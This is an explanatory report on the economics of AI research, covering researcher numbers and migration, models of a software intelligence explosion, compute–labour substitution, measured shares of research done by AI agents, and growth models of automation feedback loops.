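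A country can greatly increase its share of the world's AI research without a much larger population, as China has. China's share of AI publications rose from less than 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Its population grew by only about a tenth over the same period. Stanford HAI puts China's share lower, at 17.8 percent in 2024, or about 29 percent after excluding the 39 percent of publications whose country it could not identify.

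Many of these papers may have contributed little, but China's share of the most influential ones has also grown. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 41 had authors in China and 46 had authors in the United States, compared with 33 and 64 for 2021. Papers with authors in both countries count toward both totals.

Years of education, like the share of people who do research, cannot rise indefinitely. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of education, and those born in the 1970s got almost 14. If each extra year makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, a researcher with 20 years of education is about 2.7 times as productive as one with none. To repeat that gain, the next generation would need 40 years of education.

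### Where AI researchers live and move

The United States has more than four times as many AI authors and inventors as India. The Mainstream ranks India second with 50,460, just ahead of Germany with 48,520. The ranking probably omits or undercounts China, which publishes more than twice as many AI papers as India.

America's lead partly depends on people who trained elsewhere, and fewer of them are now coming. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Many still leave India, which had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in the data in 2025, more than twice Canada's and seven times Germany's, according to ThePrint.

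When a researcher moves from Bangalore to San Francisco, AI progress can speed up if the researcher gets more chips and better colleagues, even though the world has no more researchers than before. Since most new AI compute goes to the United States, people who can no longer move there may find it harder to do frontier research. Companies can reduce this loss by opening offices abroad, as OpenAI has done in Britain, or by giving researchers elsewhere access to their data centers. Lower migration therefore threatens American leadership more than it threatens frontier progress worldwide.

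### Whether small teams are enough

Small teams have produced some of the most important advances in AI. Three people built AlexNet. In February 2023, OpenAI had only 375 employees, and the next month it released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Most research papers also come from small groups. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that AI preprints (papers posted before formal review) averaged 5.5 authors in 2025, up from 4.4 in 2021. Papers from industry averaged about 8.

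These examples suggest that a much smaller world could still assemble a frontier team. They are weaker evidence that the team would succeed, because each group relied on the work of many people outside it. AlexNet's designers used decades of published research on neural networks and more than a million photographs that other people had collected and labeled. OpenAI built GPT-4 with the transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers had published in 2017.

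Researchers and programmers now share a very large body of AI work. Universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced about 11 percent. Programmers have put 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Most of these papers and programs probably matter little to frontier developers, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will be important.

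Small companies also hire people who were trained at larger ones. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, and both of its founders had been researchers at Google DeepMind. The company did not have to pay for the years of experiments that taught the founders how to train large models.

If a few hundred people were enough, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little reason to hire thousands more at such high pay. Their hiring suggests that they expect additional researchers to be worth their cost, even when each adds less than the last. It does not prove that research needs thousands of people, because part of the growth comes from sales and product staff.

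*GATE* offers a rough way to estimate how much less progress fewer researchers would make. It uses a λ of about 0.4 for human researchers, based on the development of Stockfish, an open chess program with unusually good records. At that value, a tenth as many researchers starting from the same technology would make 40 percent as much progress in a year, compared with 18 percent at a λ of 0.75. A small workforce that inherits a larger one's discoveries can therefore achieve far more than its size suggests. However, a chess program is a limited guide to frontier AI, where experiments cost far more.

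A small team may find it harder to build on the latest discoveries in future. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024, while their share of the most notable models grew. Citations take time to accumulate, so the 2024 figure may change. If companies are keeping more of their best methods secret, newcomers will have to rediscover those methods or hire the people who know them.

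## Whether automated research removes the need for more people

AI research cannot grow forever by recruiting people from other work. AI systems could do the research instead, but they need chips to run on. The research might then depend on compute instead of people, and it takes a large economy to pay for that compute.

### Replacing researchers with compute

In Jones's equation for ideas, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), technology A improves through research effort L. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let C be the compute that runs them, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research each unit of compute does. Research effort is then

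L = C·A

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this step back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who took it in 1985. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

When people did the research, the exponent on A was −β, so each advance slowed the next one. When AI does it, each advance also enlarges the AI workforce, which adds λ to the exponent. If λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1, growth speeds up as technology improves, even though C stays the same. With returns of 1.5, for example, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips then do 2.8 times as much research, so cumulative effort doubles again in less time.

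Economists call this a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed. If the returns are below 1, progress slows instead, though less than it would with only a constant number of human researchers.

The human population no longer appears in the equation, but the size of the economy still matters because it affects C. The time needed to climb from one level of technology, A₀, to a higher one, A₁, is

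time = (1 / δC^λ) × ∫ A^(β−λ−1) dA, from A₀ to A₁

The integral depends only on where the climb starts and ends, so the time is proportional to 1/C^λ. A world with a tenth of the compute takes 10^λ times as long, which is 10 times if λ is 1, 5.6 times if it is 0.75, and 2.5 times if it is 0.4.

The table shows how long it would take to make AI about 1,000 times as efficient, which is ten doublings. It assumes that λ is 0.75 and that the first doubling takes six months in the larger world.

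| Returns to research (λ/β) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Time for all ten with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 years | 12 years | 69 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 28 years |
| 1.5 | 5 to 6 weeks | 2.6 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 8 days | 1.7 years | 9 years |

If the returns are 1.5 or 3, the smaller world takes 2.8 years to finish its first doubling, and the larger world finishes all ten before then. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn a difference in compute into a very large difference in capability.

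These delays are overestimates if the world keeps buying chips, because at recent growth rates a world with a tenth of the compute would be only about 17 months behind. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and that no other shortage slows it.

### Estimates of the returns

The estimated returns for chips and for the whole economy differ partly because they measure progress in different units. For automated research, progress has to be measured by how much research a given amount of compute does, because L = C·A is only true for that measure.

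Tadepalli lists several estimates for AI software.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (first study) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (second study) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses values from 1.2 to 1.9 to estimate how fast an explosion could be. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

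These estimates mostly measure how much less compute developers need to train a model of a given quality. The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on inference compute, and the amount each one needs may fall at a different rate. The estimates also all come from periods when people did nearly all the research and compute was growing quickly, so they may not apply to automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips.

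### Why AI must become both more capable and more efficient

The equation L = C·A also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and a million copies of a weak AI system might not either.

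Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and people do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An improvement on a task that AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

The tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), at 0.61, the value in *GATE*. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can help:

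maximum research output = human researchers / (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output can be at most 5.9 times what the human researchers would produce alone, even with unlimited compute. If AI can do 90 percent of them, the limit is about 370 times.

Compute also limits total output, which cannot exceed the sum of what the human researchers and the AI systems could each do alone. If a company's chips can do the work of ten researchers for every researcher it employs, output can be at most 11 times what those researchers would produce alone, even if AI can do almost every task. Making AI more capable would only spread the same chips over more tasks.

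A software intelligence explosion requires both limits to rise fast enough. Tadepalli defines a return for each, and both returns must exceed 1. When cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. The best estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

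Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, only capability improved fast enough. In 7 percent, only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 percent, neither did. Tadepalli warns against treating 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

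### Why efficiency is the weaker side

Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 percent of the simulations. Capability has an advantage because a small fall in the share of human-only tasks greatly raises the limit on research. In the main estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts that share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit 11-fold. The same doubling makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to supply the labor for the next doubling.

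The capability estimate is based on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He then uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

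That last step relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If shorter tasks are included, the fit implies that long tasks make up more of the work, and the capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. Capability could therefore be a bigger obstacle than the main estimate suggests.

The efficiency returns are the yearly logarithmic growth of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at frontier companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. The table shows what each of his four sources for efficiency would imply by itself.

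| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Training compute for a language model of fixed quality | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition of fixed accuracy | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training compute, counting only methods that work at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |
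| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |

The result depends just as much on what counts as research effort. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. If frontier companies rely on ideas from the whole sector, staff growth across the sector is the better measure, and the efficiency returns rise to about 4.4. If experiment compute also counts as an input, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli's simulations include the faster growth but no rate close to 23 percent, so they may understate the chance that efficiency improves fast enough.

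Better data on how fast efficiency improves would do the most to settle the question. In the model, knowing that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

The model's estimates also suggest that as AI takes over more research, a shortage of people becomes easier to overcome than a shortage of compute. A company with a tenth of the human researchers has a tenth of the maximum research output. To make up for this, AI must cut the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5, which takes about nine months at the recent rate of software progress. To make up for having a tenth of the compute, AI must become ten times as efficient, which takes about two and a half years. Both times are too low, because a company with fewer resources would also make slower progress.

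### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would increase their number without giving them more chips. Millions of AI researchers might then spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. But they might choose their experiments more carefully and learn as much from fewer of them.

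Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee.

The first specification measures compute as the total amount used for research. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. More researchers could then make up for a lack of compute, and an explosion would require only that λ/β exceed 1.

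The second specification uses the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay because the models have grown. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

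The table shows how much research output could rise if the number of researchers became unlimited while compute stayed the same. It assumes that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, a share that Tadepalli cites.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum rise in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.89 | about 30 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

When the elasticity is below 1, automated researchers can speed up progress only temporarily. Research output approaches its maximum, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, in which case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough. When the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute's share is again two-thirds, sustained acceleration requires λ/β to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the central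 estimates for AI software.

Neither specification is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had little information on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. The first specification avoids this problem, but its elasticity fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards.

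It is still unclear how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea in a run a thousandth the size of the final one, they can run a thousand times as many tests as they could at full size. The available chips still limit the number of tests if that ratio stays the same. But AI researchers might get better at predicting large runs from small ones, and each improvement would let them run more experiments on the same chips.

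OpenAI's recent experience suggests that its researchers have more ideas than compute to test them. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report the company released in September, describes what happened after it restricted work on a new model called Astra in August. Within a week, researchers' use of chips for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while their use of chips for other models rose by 17 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the decline. This is what one would expect if compute is scarce, though it does not measure the elasticity of substitution.

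### Software gains that need more compute

Josephson's review suggested that most software gains depend on large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that supports this. They retrained old language models with and without particular improvements and used the results to estimate the gains at frontier scale. The improvements they studied made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700. The rest made training only about 2.6 times as efficient, a gain of about 9 percent a year.

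This explains the lowest estimate in the table of efficiency gains. If improvement could continue only in methods that work at any scale, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, which would rule out a software intelligence explosion. The weighted average of the other three estimates gives returns of about 1.26.

But the historical figures probably exaggerate how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Much of the gain came from methods that would have helped little with the small training runs of 2012. Today's training runs are already very large, so developers could immediately use any new method that works only at that scale. Without compute growth, they would still lose the additional benefit that existing methods bring as training runs grow. Nobody knows how many methods that work at today's scale remain undiscovered.

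The disadvantage is clearer for a world that had never been able to afford large training runs. Its algorithms would be worse, partly because researchers might abandon good ideas that did not help in small tests. Its AI researchers would therefore be less efficient as well as fewer. The 10^λ rule leaves this out because it assumes a given amount of research produces the same improvement in both worlds.

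### Why accelerating progress need not become infinite

If returns are above 1 in the equation for automated research, progress accelerates so quickly that the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord argues that even approaching such a point is harder than the equation implies, because growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote.

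One example is dA/dt = A log A, where the growth rate keeps rising, but only with the logarithm of A. Technology then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent would therefore not show that an asymptote is coming, even if the pattern continued.

The more important difference is that improvements come in steps. AI researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Suppose it is always six months, and that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 in the first generation, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. After five years, AI would be about 36 million billion times as efficient. Its efficiency would still be finite after any number of years, because only a finite number of generations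 fit into a finite time.

An asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink toward zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds four years. If the generations took 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote. The size of each generation's improvement matters much less, because even small and shrinking gains are enough if they add up to an unlimited total.

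Generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that a training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model without repeating the whole run, and better algorithms can shorten training. In some loops, an AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

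Once the generation time reaches its minimum, steady improvements in each generation produce ordinary exponential growth, which could still be very fast. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The researchers would reach this minimum after almost four years, and computers would then become about 4,000 times as fast every year. Progress would slow only later, as AI approached the limits of its chips, algorithms or training data.

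Ord's argument therefore weakens the case for an asymptote much more than the case for dangerously fast progress. AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress each year, even if the growth rate then stayed constant. The argument also makes the estimates of λ/β less decisive. Returns above 1 show only that progress is accelerating now. They could fall later, and measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote.

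Compute also affects the generation time. With a tenth of the chips, a training run that takes three months would take two and a half years. Developers would avoid most of this delay by training a smaller model, but that model would be a worse researcher. A smaller economy would therefore have a slower feedback loop or gain less from each cycle, in addition to having fewer AI researchers.

### How much research AI does now

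AI does not yet do all AI research, although the equation L = C·A assumes it does. Companies have started to measure how much it does. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an update to its September report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The table shows how many of their research tasks agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) completed without human help.

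| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone. The true improvement is smaller than the figures indicate if researchers now avoid tasks that agents usually fail, and larger if they now assign harder tasks.

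Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Better code of this kind could get more work out of the same inference compute, so the agents are weak at a type of work that could raise efficiency, the weaker side in Tadepalli's model.

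AI labor is growing very quickly. According to the September report, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours than the research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily agent usage was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found even faster recent growth. But the dollar figures can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models. If the chips and their efficiency stayed the same, growth at this pace would soon take up all of OpenAI's compute.

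Agents appear to raise research output far less than these hours of labor would suggest. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. If compute and staff substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1, these answers imply that compute accounts for about 59 percent of a team's research output, close to its two-thirds share of spending. They also imply that agents raise output by only about 23 percent. The question was hypothetical, and the calculation is rough.

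Tadepalli's model offers an explanation. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 percent in March. If 26 percent were the share of tasks that AI can do, even unlimited AI labor would multiply research output by at most 2.2. Much of the agents' work may therefore go into tasks that no longer limit progress.

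People still make most of the decisions about what to study. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote, and that over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents still struggle with research that has no clearly defined goal. That finding is tentative, since it rests on a small sample and its authors were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. If choosing good research questions remains a human task, companies will still need talented people even when agents do most of the coding and testing.

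## How automated research, better chips and higher output reinforce one another

AI companies can use the money their systems earn to buy more chips and run more automated researchers. Those researchers may then find ways to make the next chips cheaper.

Kremer's model of the ancient world had a similar loop, in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output enough to support more people. The loop ended when rising incomes led people to have fewer children. Higher output still produces more machines, however, and if machines can do research, a richer world again gets more researchers. The supply of new ideas then depends on output instead of population.

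### Four loops in one model

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a growth model around these feedback loops. A simple version starts from the amount of work that all AI systems together can do:

AI labor = software efficiency × price-performance of chips × spending on compute

If spending on compute is a fixed share of output, AI labor grows whenever software or chips improve or the economy grows. AI labor can in turn contribute to all three. AI that does software research gets more work out of each chip, and AI that does chip research makes compute cheaper. AI that does research in other fields, such as materials or energy, makes the economy more productive, which leaves more money for compute. AI that does ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions, raises output directly.

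These loops may fade or accelerate. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising until the model's curve reaches infinity at a finite date, if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in the production of goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research, and fA in research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in the corresponding field, with λ set to 1. Owners of capital receive a share α of income, and labor receives the remaining 1−α.

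Each term gives the share of an increase in AI labor that one loop adds back. If AI does half of all software research, a 1 percent rise in AI labor raises software research effort by 0.5 percent. If βS is 1, software eventually becomes 0.5 percent more efficient, which adds 0.5 percent to AI labor. When the four loops together add more than the original 1 percent, each increase in AI labor leads to a larger one.

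The last term includes 1−α because better technology also leads to more investment in ordinary machines and buildings, which raises output further. If labor earns 60 percent of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent.

### How little automation is enough

Take a βS of 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1. The values for hardware and other technology match the earlier estimates for chips and the American economy. With a labor share of 60 percent, the condition becomes

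fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.54 times that share, so it exceeds 1 once the share passes 13 percent. The threshold is the same with a labor share of two-thirds.

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| All production and research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
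| Software research only | 100% |

Software research alone is on the borderline, because even full automation brings the sum only to 1. That result depends on the choice of βS. At the highest of the central estimates of returns to software research, 1.89, AI would need to do only 53 percent of the research to bring the sum to 1. At the lowest, 0.83, even full automation would leave the sum below 1 unless another loop added to it.

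Hardware research matters most because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. Automating a given share of hardware research adds five times as much to the sum as automating the same share of production. The low threshold therefore depends on chips continuing to improve as they have since the 1970s. The table shows how the 13 percent figure changes if they do not.

| Change in assumptions | Threshold if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere |
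|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Chip ideas get harder to find twice as fast (βH of 0.4) | 20% |
| Chips stop improving | 39% |
| Chips and AI software both stop improving | 65% |

Growth could still be explosive even in the last case. The number of AIs would keep rising, because a growing economy could pay for more of the same chips. Research on everything else would also continue.

Below the threshold, lasting growth still requires a growing population. But automation makes each additional person go further, and its effect increases sharply near the threshold. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the simple version of the model gives these long-run growth rates:

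| Share of tasks AI does in every sector | Long-run growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| Above 13% | no steady rate |

Growth doubles when AI does about 7 percent of tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the doubling point at 8 percent. In this model, long-run growth depends on population growth at 12 percent automation but not at 14 percent, so a modest change in what AI can do would end the dependence Jones described.

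### What the six-year simulation assumes

Meeting the condition does not mean an explosion would happen soon, because just above the threshold, output might take many decades to become infinite. Davidson and colleagues also simulate a much stronger case, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The loops then add up to 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33, and output in the model becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years.

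The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress. It leaves out bottlenecks between tasks, so enough AI work in one task can always make up for a shortage of human work in another. Davidson and colleagues call the calibration back-of-the-envelope and say their result is about what is possible.

Chip factories also have long lead times, so a discovery about chips cannot immediately increase the supply of compute. Ord's argument about generation times applies here too. The six-year figure is better evidence that the loops could become very strong than that output would soar within six years.

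### Tasks that hold back the rest

The thresholds assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. At that value, the least productive tasks limit what the economy can produce, however good machines become at the others.

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, and machines can suddenly do an infinite amount of them. If nothing else changes, output rises to

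new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the gain for two groups of tasks, using Jones and Tonetti's assumption that half of all labor income, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of GDP | Gain if σ is 0.3 | Gain if σ is 0.5 | Gain if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
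| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would thus raise total output by less than a fifth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple example. A computer can invert a large matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

The strongest evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent. The price of computers fell faster than their use grew, as happens to an abundant input when the elasticity is below 1. Studies of capital and labor as a whole mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value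 for individual tasks must be lower.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, explains the history of computers differently in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Each doubling of computing power used to bring the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, because computers could do few of the economy's tasks. Shulman expects the return to rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work. His explanation is compatible with a low elasticity, but it implies that past returns to computing are a poor guide to AI that can replace people in most jobs.

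The gains in the table are also low because displaced cognitive workers don't move into physical work. If they all did, and were as productive as the people already doing it, the economy would have twice as much physical labor. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. That is still far from explosive growth, and many office workers would be less productive at physical work than this scenario assumes.

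### Slow growth followed by an explosion

In Jones and Tonetti's account of American growth since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and most progress came from giving machines more tasks. If machines had still done only the tasks they did in 1950, the private economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

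Their model of the future includes the same loop from output to research and back, and it has two versions. The first continues the pattern of the whole private economy, where machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In that version, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where automation ran at 4.2 percent a year. In that version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and becomes infinite around 2060.

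Jones and Tonetti calculate a single number for the strength of their loops, much like the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition, and the threshold for an explosion is again 1. The number is 0.95 for the whole economy and 2.06 for the computer industry. By both papers' calculations, the loops could therefore be strong enough for an explosion. The papers differ mainly on how long the remaining human tasks would delay it.

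If machines can never do some essential tasks, the explosion does not happen. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Output could still become very large before growth slowed. In an economy where people did every task, automating 95 percent of them would raise output 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs and about 72-fold if everyone moved to the remaining 5 percent.

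The estimates of past automation are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the measured advantage of machines over people in the private economy would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The forecasts also base the pace of automation on history, and even the computer industry's history may not show how fast AI can take over work.

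### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter and that growth tapers off if AI keeps doing the same tasks. But they argue that growth can continue, or even explode, if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

A simple case shows roughly what "quickly enough" means. Suppose machines do their tasks in practically unlimited amounts and a constant number of people share the rest. Each time the human share of tasks halves, output grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), which is 2.7 if σ is 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and 5.9 if σ is 0.61, as in *GATE*.

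| Time for the human share of tasks to halve | Growth per year if σ is 0.3 | Growth per year if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years (past rate in the private economy) | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 16.5 years (past rate in the computer industry) | 6% | 11% |
| 10 years | 10% | 19% |
| 5 years | 22% | 43% |
| 3 years | 39% | 81% |

The speed of automation matters at least as much as the elasticity. Even if weak links limit growth as strongly as Jones and Tonetti assume, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the human share of tasks halves every three and a half years. If Anthropic's figures for its own research and development measure the share of tasks that AI can do, the human share there fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months. At that pace it would halve in about a year. But these figures cover one software company, and AI still does little of the economy's physical work.

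Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. Other critics accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. The table shows that this forecast requires most of the economy, including physical jobs, to change within a few years, and rapid progress in coding and mathematics is not yet evidence of such a change.

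### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

*GATE* also models the loop in which investment buys compute, compute enables automation, and automation raises output, which funds more investment. An imaginary planner controls the whole economy and divides output among consumption, investment in AI and other investment. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows exactly what each investment in AI will achieve.

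This planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). That is 24 percent of world output and about 66 times what the five largest American spenders put into all their capital projects that year. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all their work would be worth a huge investment even if the money made it arrive only a few years sooner.

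Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, since chip factories and packaging plants were struggling to fill far smaller orders. *GATE* makes rapid investment more expensive, but evidently not by enough to reflect this limit. Real companies also capture only part of the value of their research and do not know whether full automation is possible. When Potlogea and Ho added both problems to the model, the planner still invested 15 percent of world output. They could not identify the main reason for the gap between the model's investment and actual investment.

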